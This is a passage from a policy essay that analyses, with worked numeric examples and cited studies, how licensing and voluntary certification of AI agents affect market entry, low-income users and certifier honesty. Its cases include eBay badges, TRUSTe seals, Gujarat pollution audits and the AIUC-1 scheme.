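These devices already had long safety records, which few kinds of agent have. The case for testing is stronger for newer technology. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared device rules in the US and the EU. They estimated that the stricter US testing was close to the best level and that Europe would gain from more testing, because the information buyers gained was worth the cost and delay.

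### When eBay made its badge harder to earn

In September 2009 the online marketplace eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a stricter "Top Rated Seller" badge, which required sellers to have very few complaints. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%, though those without one could still sell on the site.

A stricter badge can help sellers who cannot qualify for it. Suppose three sellers have quality scores of 9, 6 and 3. If the badge requires a 6, buyers expect an average of 7.5 from the sellers with a badge and 3 from the one without. If it requires a 9, they expect 9 from the seller with a badge and an average of 4.5 from the two without. The best and worst sellers both gain, and the one in the middle loses. In theory, a stricter badge should attract more very good and very bad newcomers and fewer mediocre ones.

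Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) tested this across about 400 product categories in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*. Under the new rules, fewer than 10% of badge holders would have lost their badge in some categories, and about half in others. In the first three months, categories had 1.2% more entrants for each extra 10% of badges lost, according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 3%. From the seventh month, the difference was no longer detectable.

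The improvement in quality lasted longer, with average quality among newcomers still up more in the harder-hit categories seven to twelve months later. The researchers measured quality by the share of a seller's transactions that received positive feedback. Quality clearly rose among the top fifth of newcomers. Results for lower-quality newcomers followed the predicted pattern but could be due to chance, so the evidence for an influx of very bad sellers is weak.

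The AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) reports that buyers in the 2023 study gained mainly in categories with many complaints. Xiang Hui, one of the researchers, suggests that a ride-hailing company might do better with a lower standard, since passengers don't need an exceptional driver. A lower standard may also suit AI agents that book restaurants.

The study shows that a demanding badge needn't deter newcomers if they can sell without one, an option that a licence would remove. It doesn't show that a certificate can introduce an unknown seller to the public. About 85% of the "entrants" were existing eBay sellers moving into a new category, and they brought their ratings with them. A true newcomer couldn't get the badge, because it required at least 100 sales in the previous year. AIUC-1 tests the agent instead of its sales record, so a new supplier could have the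 certificate before its first sale.

### Developers, builders and hobbyists

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies that train their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from companies that adapt somebody else's, such as Harvey and Sierra. Another €34,000 for an assessment makes no difference to a company that has already spent hundreds of millions on training a model, but it could matter a great deal to a four-person company that adapts one for dentists.

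The smaller company also knows less about what it is selling. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that firms modifying a model may lack the information they need to find its risks, while the model's developer can't foresee every modification. They expect rules on model developers to be necessary, and would add duties for firms that modify models only where those firms could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

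Placing the whole burden on the builder can make agents less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes an AI model and a builder that turns it into a product. Suppose each point of safety in the finished agent earns 2, which they split equally, and adding s points costs either of them s²/100.

| Rule | Points the developer adds | Points the builder adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
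|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| The agent must reach 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| The model must reach 60 and the agent 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 84 | 84 |

If a safety rule applies only to the builder, the developer can stop spending on safety because the builder has to make up the difference. The agent ends up less safe than it would be with no rule, and the builder loses most of its profit. If suitable rules apply to both firms, neither can leave the work to the other, so safety and both firms' profits rise.

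In the full model the firms bargain over how to split the revenue, so the builder might lose less than the table suggests. The model also assumes that buyers can tell how safe a product is and will pay for safety, which is often untrue of agents. Still, a legislator who wants to protect small builders should be wary of a rule that applies only to the company selling the finished agent.

A hobbyist who gives an agent away has no revenue from it, so they would have to pay even a modest fee out of their own pocket. A stake like AgentCity's would be too expensive, and even registering under the AI AGENT Act might put some people off. Because anyone can change an open-source project's code, a certificate would cover only one version.

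One solution is to make whoever uses a free agent to serve customers responsible for testing it. A company that earns money from an open-source agent can pay to have its own version tested, so the volunteers who wrote the code don't have to. This would not cover a private user whose untested agent harms strangers. A narrow rule could cover agents with dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, whether or not anyone charges for them.

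### Whether incumbents want licensing

Critics of licensing suspect that established companies support it to keep rivals out, and those companies could gain from it. Suppose a compulsory assessment costs a large supplier €34,273 and each customer brings in €400 of profit a year. The supplier recovers that cost in the first year if the rule stops 86 customers from switching to a newcomer.

Laufer and colleagues note that large technology companies have welcomed or even encouraged some proposals for regulating AI, and Shahidi and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape the rules to reinforce their position. Neither observation proves that a company supports a rule for that reason. A company that already tests its agents carefully would also want careless competitors to bear the same cost, and its managers may sincerely think the rule is needed.

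The details a company lobbies for would help reveal its motives. A company that wanted to block rivals would favour high fixed fees and long waits, and would oppose discounts and shared certificates. A company that cared mainly about safety would have no reason to object to a strict test that a small rival could take cheaply.

Lighter rules for medical devices brought in far more inexperienced firms than experienced ones. The old rules had therefore been protecting experienced firms, as the critics argue, though the results don't show that anyone intended this.

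Supporters of licensing reply that the barrier exists anyway, because large buyers already refuse vendors without certificates. This is partly true, as the spread of SOC 2 shows. If large companies come to expect AIUC-1 too, a supplier whose first customer would be a bank will have to pay for a certificate even if the law doesn't require one.

But many suppliers start with smaller customers. Suppose a new company makes €200 a year from each customer and would pay the discounted fee of €27,418 for an assessment. If certification is voluntary, it can sell to small businesses until it has 138 customers, then get the certificate and approach the bank. If it needs a licence, it has to find the money before it has any customers. A bank can also make an exception and try out a promising agent on harmless work, which a licensing law usually doesn't allow.

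### Making entry easier

Shared certificates, like the one that ElevenLabs's customers build on, could cut costs the most. If testing a common component costs 30,000 and 200 builders use it, each builder's share is 150. But small suppliers then come to depend on a few certified platforms, which may raise prices or compete with them. Certifiers could reduce this risk by accepting any component that passes, including open-source ones.

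Certificates could also be narrower. Zhang and Xu argue that permission to compare products shouldn't automatically let an agent pay for them, and that permission to summarise messages shouldn't let it send any. A new supplier could start with a cheap certificate for comparing prices and later buy the more demanding test for making payments.

Exempting small companies is simpler, but it can discourage them from growing. Suppose companies with fewer than 1,000 customers are exempt, the fee is €27,418 a year and each customer brings in €50 of profit. A company with 999 customers makes €49,950. It would need 1,548 customers to make as much after the fee, so it may prefer to stay small. A fee that rises gradually with sales avoids this. Exemptions also don't address harm to third parties, since a small company can run an agent that moves millions of euros. A limit on how much money the agent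 may handle would reflect that risk better than the number of customers.

Provisional approval would let a supplier sell while it waits for the full assessment, perhaps to at most 500 customers. If a bad agent did an average of 20 of outside harm per customer, the cap would limit the expected damage to 10,000. A cap makes sense for common, small losses, but not for an agent that could cause a disaster on its first day. Provisional approval would also let newcomers build the track record they need to earn badges like eBay's. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) studied an experiment in which a large online marketplace added an easier tier of certification that depended less on a seller's history.

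Fee discounts help less than they seem to, because they don't reduce staff time or delay. BSI's 20% discount for micro firms saves them less than €7,000. The money might do more good as a grant to the first applicant in each new category, since the regulator learns from that application what to ask everyone else. Publishing clear guidance before anyone applies could be even cheaper.

### Counting who enters

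Testing whether a rule keeps small suppliers out requires counting the companies that make their first sale of an agent each quarter, before and after the rule. The count should cover companies rather than agents, since one company can launch dozens of agents, and should separate new companies from those that already sell something else. It should also include companies selling similar agents that the rule doesn't cover, for comparison.

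Suppose 200 new companies a year start selling hiring agents and another 200 start selling scheduling agents. After a rule on hiring agents, the numbers fall to 120 and 180. Entry is down by 40% in hiring, but a fall of 10% would probably have happened anyway, so the rule accounts for a drop of about a third. Two hundred companies in each group is roughly the minimum needed to detect an effect that large. Detecting a drop of a fifth would take about 670. (Both figures assume that companies decide independently, and real markets are less orderly.)

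The count would have to begin before the legislature announces the rule, because some companies will give up as soon as they hear about it. App launches, for example, had already started to fall before GDPR took effect. The count should also continue for at least two years, since eBay's rise in entry faded after six months.

A drop in entry isn't necessarily bad. The researchers should also count how many newcomers reach, say, 1,000 paying customers within two years, and check how often their agents fail. If the number of successful newcomers falls by a third as well, and neither failures nor harm to third parties decrease, the rule is keeping out suppliers that customers would have wanted. If that number holds steady while failures become rarer, the rule is mostly keeping out bad agents.

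The same data could show whether a certificate helps unknown suppliers. Those that barely pass the test should be much like those that barely fail, so if the ones that pass then win many more customers from established brands, the certificate is probably the reason.

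## What happens to users with little money

A rule that drives cheap suppliers out of a market also takes away the services their customers were buying. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, worked out who gains and who loses. In Shapiro's model, professionals can skimp on their work because customers can't see its quality straight away. A licence forces them all to train. Training makes good work easier to do, so they do it more often, as Svorny explains in a survey of the research, *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (1997).

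Shapiro found that licensing can increase the total gain if customers can't see how much training a professional has. But it tends to benefit customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't.

Some customers don't need a good agent, because a mediocre one is fine for choosing a film, while others need one but can't pay for it. If a good agent would save its user 100 in tax, somebody with 30 in the bank wants it as much as anyone else but can't pay more than 30. A model that measures value by what people will pay doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of customer.

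In the worked example of good and bad agents, an uncertified agent sells for up to 20 and a certified one costs at least 85. Suppose there are five agents of each kind, five buyers with 100 to spend and five with 30. With voluntary certificates, the richer buyers get the good agents and the poorer ones get the bad agents. A ban on uncertified agents cuts the total gain from 125 to 75, and the poorer buyers and their suppliers bear the whole loss. Compared with having no assurance at all, the ban raises the total from 50 to 75. A legislator who made only that comparison might call the ban a success, even though the buyers with 30 could no longer afford an agent.

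These buyers lose because the ban removes the cheap agent. They couldn't afford a good agent even if certification were free, since a good agent costs 70 to supply without a certificate.

Shapiro found the same pattern of winners and losers for voluntary certification, which is more surprising because nobody has to buy a certified service. The example shows one way it could happen. Suppose eight agents in ten are good and competition has pushed the price down to 70. Five buyers can spend 100 and five can spend only 75, so everyone can buy an agent worth 84 on average. Once certificates are available, five good suppliers get certified and sell to the richer buyers for just under 86, which is a slightly better deal for those buyers than an uncertified agent at 70. That leaves the other buyers with three good agents and two bad ones, worth 68 on average. A good agent costs more than that to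 supply, so the last three good suppliers leave, and the buyers with 75 can get only bad agents.

Svorny adds that people who want high quality may gain from a ban because of economies of scale. If a good agent costs 1,000,000 to develop and has 10,000 users, each must contribute 100. If a ban on cheaper agents pushes another 5,000 people into buying it, each contributes about 67. The original users save a third because people who would have preferred something cheaper now share the development cost.

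Kleiner and Soltas didn't split their estimate of customers' losses by income, and an average can hide differences between customers. Suppose the price rises by 10. If every customer values the improvement at 8, each loses 2. If half value it at 12 and half at 4, the average is still 8, but half gain 2 and the rest lose 6.

### Childcare in poorer and richer areas

Research on childcare gives more direct evidence because it shows the effects of regulation separately for poorer and richer areas. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, followed American childcare centres and local markets over time as states changed their rules. Because they compared each market with its own past, they were less likely to mistake a long-standing difference between states for an effect of regulation.

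Regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones.

If a rule adds 600 a year to the cost of caring for each child, a centre with 40 children needs another 24,000 a year. Parents in a rich area may pay it, and some will welcome the better care. If parents in a poor area can't, the centre closes. A child who no longer attends a centre doesn't benefit from better care in those that remain, and may end up with an unregulated carer or a busy relative.

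An AI agent can serve rich and poor users everywhere, so richer users can cover most of the cost of testing it. A childcare centre can't spread its costs this way because it serves one neighbourhood. Agents that only poor users need, such as one that appeals against refused welfare benefits, are more like the childcare centre in the poor area.

### Doing the wiring yourself

People who can't afford a professional sometimes do the job themselves. In a letter about a Texas licensing bill, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (1989) cited research by the economists Carroll and Gaston as showing that places with restrictive licensing of electricians had higher death rates from electric shock, apparently because more people did their own electrical work.

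The letter also cites a review that found accidental electrocution rates up to ten times higher in the seven states with the strictest licensing rules, mainly long experience requirements and an oral exam. Licensing alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference. People also die from touching power lines and farm machinery, and a state with many such deaths might tighten its rules in response. Svorny praises Carroll and Gaston's measures of quality as innovative but warns that researchers can only presume that such measures reflect the quality of the service.

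The mechanism is plausible even if the figure isn't. Suppose electricians leave a dangerous fault in 2% of jobs, amateurs leave one in 10%, and amateurs do 20% of all jobs, so the overall rate is 3.6%. Stricter licensing then halves the electricians' rate to 1% but raises their prices. If the higher prices increase the amateurs' share to 29%, the overall rate returns to 3.6%.

Bad wiring can also burn down the house next door, as the Federal Trade Commission staff pointed out. A ban meant to prevent harm to outsiders could therefore increase it by driving people to riskier alternatives. Somebody who can't afford an approved agent might download a free one, give it all their passwords and run it with no supplier watching for trouble.

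### Letting nurses do more

Rules on nurse practitioners provide evidence from the opposite direction. These nurses have advanced training and can do some of a doctor's work. Some US states let them practise independently, and others require a doctor to supervise them.

In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) used insurance claims to measure how occupational licensing rules affected the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up for a healthy child. They found that stricter rules raised the price by 3 to 16%, and found no evidence that the rules affected outcomes that might be connected to quality or safety.

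Giving nurse practitioners more independence raised their wages and lowered doctors' wages, which suggests that patients were using nurses in place of doctors. Doctors therefore have a financial reason to oppose such reforms, and would have a similar reason to oppose medical AI agents.

Insurance claims leave out people without insurance, for whom a price rise matters most. There is also some evidence on health from *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*, which used three waves of a national survey to compare changes in states that gave nurse practitioners independence with changes in other states. Parents rated their children's health higher after the reforms. Parents' ratings are a common and validated measure, though they could also reflect the reassurance of seeing somebody sooner.

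These reforms gave more authority to people who already had years of training and a licence. They are evidence for letting cheaper qualified providers do more, but they offer little support for letting untested agents do the same work.

### Why poorer users may need more protection

Supporters of compulsory standards can answer that poor users have the most to fear from a bad agent, because they can't afford to have an accountant check its work, such as a tax return.

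In the worked example, a bad agent was worth 20 to its user. Suppose it also makes a mistake one time in ten that costs the user 300. The expected loss is 30, so the agent is worth −10. A user who doesn't know this and pays 20 for it ends up 30 worse off on average. A ban saves them that 30, whereas a voluntary certificate doesn't protect someone who can't afford a certified agent.

The same mistake also does more damage to somebody with little money. A person with savings of 10,000 can absorb a loss of 300, but a person with 250 may miss the rent. Suing is no use to either of them if it costs more than 300, and the poorer person urgently needs the money back. This is a reason to be stricter with agents aimed at poor users, even though those users are the most sensitive to price.

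Svorny gives the standard reply that when licensing raises prices, people who make poor choices and have little money may make even worse choices on the black market. Neither argument holds in general, because the effect of a ban depends on what people do once they can't buy the agent.

### When the alternative is no professional at all

Many people with a legal problem never see a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Comparing an AI agent with a good lawyer is therefore misleading for most of these people.

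Suppose tenants facing eviction keep their homes 60% of the time with a lawyer, 40% with an AI agent and 25% on their own. Of 1,000 tenants who use the agent, 100 would otherwise have hired a lawyer and 900 would have had no help. With the agent, 20 more tenants in the first group lose their homes, while 135 more in the second group keep theirs. A licensing test that required the agent to do as well as a lawyer would keep it off the market, and 115 more tenants overall would lose their homes.

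The agent does more harm than good once more than 43% of its users would otherwise have had a lawyer. This could happen if tenants who can afford a lawyer choose the agent to save money, or if a government cuts legal aid because agents are available.

Whether an imperfect agent is worth using also depends on what happens to somebody who does nothing. A tenant who ignores a court summons will probably lose by default, so even a mediocre legal agent may help. In finance, doing nothing is often fairly safe. Somebody who leaves 2,000 in a savings account loses a little to inflation, while an agent that moves the money into a risky investment could lose most of it. The case for letting people use imperfect agents is therefore weaker for investing than for fighting an eviction.

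Medicine falls between the two. Most colds get better without help, so bad advice about them does little harm. But an agent that tells someone with chest pain to rest can be much worse than no agent, because the person might otherwise have gone to hospital. A test for a cheap medical agent could focus on whether it recognises the cases it should pass to a human, which may cost less than testing everything a doctor knows.

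Two US states have taken different approaches to medical agents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Delaware act that took effect on 23 April 2026 clarifies that nonhuman entities, including AI agents, can't be licensed as nurses, doctors or physician assistants, or use those titles.

The restriction on titles does almost no harm to poor users and may stop some of them from mistaking an agent for a nurse. The bar on licences could become harmful because it closes off the obvious way for an agent to earn permission to treat patients by itself, however well it performs. The harm to patients who can't get a doctor will grow as agents improve. The act's wording doesn't stop a licensed doctor from using an agent, which might lower prices a little, but the patient would still be paying for the doctor's time.

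In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The AI's job is narrow because a doctor has already chosen the drug, so it doesn't have to make a diagnosis. Under the plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone.

If the doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, they can be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below about 1.2%. That would be reassuring if most mistakes were harmless delays, but not if they were dangerous drug combinations. Judging the pilot also requires estimating how many patients would otherwise have run out of medicine. A system that wrongly renews one prescription in 200 could still improve patients' health overall if 5% of them would have run out, but it would be hard to justify if nearly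 all of them would have got a renewal from their own doctor the same week.

### Four ways to keep agents affordable

A tiered standard would add a cheaper certificate for simpler agents. Suppose a basic agent costs 18 to supply and is worth 40 to its user, and a test for dangerous mistakes adds 5. The total is 23, so a buyer with 30 can afford a certified agent. The lower tier should drop tests of convenience or polish before it drops tests for harm to strangers, who shouldn't face more danger because an agent's user is poor. Tiers won't help if the cheapest acceptable agent still costs 70. Some buyers will also assume that a basic certificate guarantees more than it does.

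A subsidy would let poor users buy the agents that richer people use. In the worked example, a buyer with 30 needs a voucher for 55 to afford the certified agent at 85. If the agent is worth 100 to them, they gain 70, which is better than receiving 55 in cash. If it is worth only 60 to them, they gain 30 and would rather have the cash. Vouchers therefore make the most sense for agents that prevent large losses, such as one that handles an eviction case.

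Suppliers can in effect subsidize poorer users by charging richer ones more. If an agent costs 3 per user to run and richer customers have already covered the cost of testing it, the supplier can still profit by charging poorer users 5. Svorny observes that doctors who charged richer patients more may have increased their incomes without treating fewer people. Charging different prices works less well if the users who pay less get a weaker model, because the certificate for the expensive version doesn't cover it.

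A disclosure rule, unlike a ban, would let people keep buying untested agents but require suppliers to state plainly that nobody independent had tested them. This would help because people don't draw the right conclusion when a supplier says nothing about testing. According to Svorny, even Leland, who made the case for minimum standards, preferred certification to licensing because it is less intrusive. But a warning doesn't give poor users a better agent to buy, and many people will click past it. It also wouldn't protect strangers whom the agent might harm.

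A free public agent may be the cheapest option for needs that many people share. Suppose a government spends 2 million to build and test an agent that fills in benefit forms, and running it costs 1 per user. With 500,000 users, the total is 2.5 million, or 5 per user. Giving each of them a 55 voucher would cost 27.5 million. But with 10,000 users, the public agent would cost 201 per user, so vouchers are better for rarer needs.

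The government would also have a conflict of interest if the department that pays benefits ran the agent that claims them. An independent body could run it, and an outside certifier should test it as strictly as any other agent. Users would still depend on continued political support for the agent. The US government dropped Direct File, its free tax-filing service, after two filing seasons.

A government can combine these measures. It could run a free agent for benefit claims, offer vouchers for eviction cases, and require only a warning on agents that recommend films. Some users of all three are poor, but that is little reason to treat them alike.

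### Finding out who stops using agents

A supplier's total sales can't show whether a rule has shut out poor users, because richer users may have replaced them. Researchers would need to survey people at different incomes before and after a rule takes effect, along with similar people in places without the rule. The survey would also need to include people who don't use agents, since suppliers' records leave them out.

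Suppose 30% of low-income people use a legal or financial agent before a licensing rule and 25% use one afterwards. To detect that fall, surveys before and after the rule would each need about 1,250 low-income people. To show that use fell by five percentage points more among poor people than among rich people, each survey would need roughly twice that number from each income group.

Surveyors should then ask former users what they did when they next had a problem. The rule probably helped them if most went to a professional or a certified agent, and fewer lost money or missed treatment. It probably hurt them if most did nothing or used an unapproved agent, even if the agents still on sale were better.

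People don't always know what they would have done without an agent, so a government could also offer vouchers for one by lottery to low-income tenants with a court date. It could then compare how often winners and losers used an agent, hired a lawyer, and kept their homes. If winners hired lawyers as often as losers did and kept their homes more often, the agent would be helping people who otherwise had nobody. If winners hired lawyers less often and lost their homes more often, the case for a strict standard would be much stronger.

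## Whether voluntary certificates can be trusted

Most of the calculations so far depend on certificates being accurate. But suppliers usually pay the certifiers that test their agents, and a certifier that fails an agent may lose that supplier's business.

In the worked example, a good agent is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, a bad one is worth 20, and the certificate costs 15 per sale. If five good suppliers get certified and make one sale each, the certifier collects 75. If it also passes one bad agent, it collects 90. Buyers who know the mix will still pay up to about 87 for a certified agent, and good suppliers need only 85, so they stay. A second bad agent would cut the average value to 77, and the good suppliers would leave. But if buyers don't know that bad agents are being certified, the certifier can pass five of them and double its income from 75 to 150.

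### Revealing very little

A certifier can also withhold useful information from buyers without lying. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn each seller's quality and then choose how much to publish. In some markets, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

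Suppose ten agents each have a different quality score from 1 to 10, each point is worth 8 to a buyer, and the agents cost nothing to supply. The certifier gives all ten a badge and publishes no scores. The average agent with a badge scores 5.5 and is worth 44. Buyers assume that an agent without a badge scores 1 and is worth 8, so every supplier will pay up to 36 for the badge. The certifier charges 36 and collects 360 in total, and buyers learn nothing because every agent has the badge.

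If the certifier published exact scores instead, suppliers with low scores wouldn't pay. It could collect at most 120, for example by charging 24 each to the five suppliers that score 6 or more.

The badge is worth 36 only because buyers assume the worst about an agent without one. Buyers in the laboratory were less suspicious than that of sellers who disclosed nothing, so a real certifier would have to charge less. It would also have to fail agents that would leave buyers worse off, or buyers might stop buying.

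Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A supplier with a score of 10 would rather use a certifier that publishes it, and when that supplier leaves, the average score among the rest falls. However, Lizzeri assumes that certifiers are truthful about whatever they publish. If certifiers can pass agents that should fail, competition may have the opposite effect, because suppliers can look for the most lenient certifier.

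Certificates commonly show only a pass. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, typically keep the exact results confidential. There can be an innocent reason for this, since a supplier with a middling score might pay for a certificate that showed only a pass but not for one that published its score of 5. AIUC-1 holders have a fuller report, but buyers have to ask for it.

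### Privacy seals

In the early 2000s, organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold privacy seals to websites that met their rules. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) used a list of about half a million popular sites to check whether the sites with seals were safer.

The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a different email address to find out which forms led to junk mail, and installed the programs it found on virtual computers to look for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

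| Sites | Number | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A certificate is evidence of a good supplier only if good suppliers are more likely to have one than bad suppliers are. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal, so the seal was evidence against a site. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

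TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. According to its fact sheet, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely. Its member sites were less likely than average to be untrustworthy, but only three were, so the difference could be due to chance. Its strictness doesn't seem to have helped its business. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

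TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if the seal were useless, because a site can rewrite its privacy policy and keep behaving badly. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and signing up for them led to 485 emails a week.

A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and didn't limit how many emails a site sent or what software it offered. But many users probably thought the seal meant a site was safe. Buyers could make a similar mistake with AIUC-1, which doesn't set how often an agent must complete its work.

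By Edelman's measure, none of the 61 sites certified by TRUSTe in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. (The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4% because it includes less popular sites. Edelman also had to judge past members by their behaviour at the time of his study.) He suggests that the first members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites then exploited because users were slow to notice the change. The fact that reputable companies were the first to get AIUC-1 is therefore weak evidence of what the certificate will be worth in a few years.

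### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution each year. Under safeguards in place from the start, an auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

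1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund.
3. They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings, in unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, they paid 52,500 rupees to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Factories under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

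Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of factories under the old system. Only 7% of the auditors' readings for particulates, an air pollutant, were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most.

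The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without the repeat readings, a factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain customers by being known for leniency. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors would still skimp on measurements. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

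### Compulsory audits have the same problem

The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and a factory that didn't submit one risked closure. Making assurance compulsory therefore doesn't make it honest. It may even protect a bad certifier, because suppliers have to keep buying certificates after customers have stopped believing them. The advantage of a compulsory scheme is that the authorities can act on the results. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories.

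The same conflict of interest could arise under the EU AI Act, which usually lets a supplier that needs an outside assessor choose and pay it. Weil (2026) gives two American examples in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. Developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, and Weil expects them to choose lenient ones.

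The government could withdraw a lax verifier's licence, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to police verifiers would have much less need of them. The experiment in Gujarat suggests this is too pessimistic, because outside engineers had to repeat only a fifth of the readings. Still, everyone there agreed on how to measure pollution, and there is no such agreement yet for an agent's safety.

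### One company, several jobs

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Lenny Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the security researcher Zack Korman sees conflicts of interest at every step.

Zeltser adds two concerns about the supplier's role. The supplier picks its auditor, so auditors that promise a quick and easy audit may win more work. And because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", the supplier decides which agent to submit and which tools and data the audit covers. A supplier with one careful agent and one reckless agent could get the careful one certified and let customers assume the other is just as safe.

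AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so suppliers can't shop around for an easy tester. But suppliers pay AIUC every year, which gives it a reason to want them to renew. Co-founder Rune Kvist broadly confirmed a price range of five to six figures in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC.

Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

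### Would AIUC pay for its mistakes?

AIUC's founders reply that a rating agency had only its reputation to lose, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". If it certifies bad agents, claims will rise and it will lose money.

The other co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, said in the interview that AIUC would become a managing general agent, which arranges policies on behalf of other insurers. Those insurers pay the claims, but AIUC can lose commission because its income depends on how much profit they make. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes the same arrangement and names Beazley as one of the insurers.

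Suppose AIUC gets 20% of the insurers' profit and a risky supplier offers it 100,000 a year for a certificate. If the supplier's agents are likely to cause 100,000 a year in claims, certifying them costs AIUC an average of 20,000 in lost profit share, so it still comes out 80,000 ahead. Expected claims would have to exceed 500,000 before it lost money. If the insurers' total profit would otherwise have been 2 million, AIUC can't lose more than 400,000 of its share, however large the claim. (The real percentages aren't public, so these are only illustrations.)

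A certified supplier may also have no insurance, and Dattani said that low-risk agents might not need it. AIUC then collects the certificate fee without the risk of paying claims.

Even the insurers carry only part of a very large loss, and neither they nor AIUC pay for harm that a policy excludes. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, repeats the claim that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. The $50 million maximum that Drata reports would leave $150 million of that unpaid. A similar product from Testudo has a limit of $9.25 million per customer, according to Atrium, one of the insurers backing it.

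The founders argue more convincingly that if losses were high, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. Established insurers have a lot of their own money at risk, so they have good reason to pay attention, but they might be slow to notice high losses.

Suppose a careful certifier's agents each have a 1% chance of a serious claim in a year, and a lax certifier's have a 2% chance. If each certifier had 100 insured agents, the careful one's would average one claim a year and the lax one's two, and an insurer would need about ten years of data to have a good chance of telling the certifiers apart. With 1,000 agents each, it would need about one year, plus the time to settle the claims. Dattani said disputes over early cyber insurance took years to get through the courts. He also said companies are writing off most of their small AI losses, which insurers might never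 see. A young company that has to find customers this year may not worry much about claims that arrive in five years.

Kvist takes Underwriters Laboratories as his model and considers it a success. Weil agrees that it worked well early on, but points out that fire insurers backed it then because they had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt. An AI agent that attacks a stranger's computer harms someone other than its buyer, so its supplier doesn't face the same pressure from customers.

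### Making certifiers stricter

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the risk itself or hire a tester, so the tester would work for the company that pays if the assessment is wrong. Insurers would still have too little reason to worry about disasters larger than they could pay for, so Weil would also make them disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

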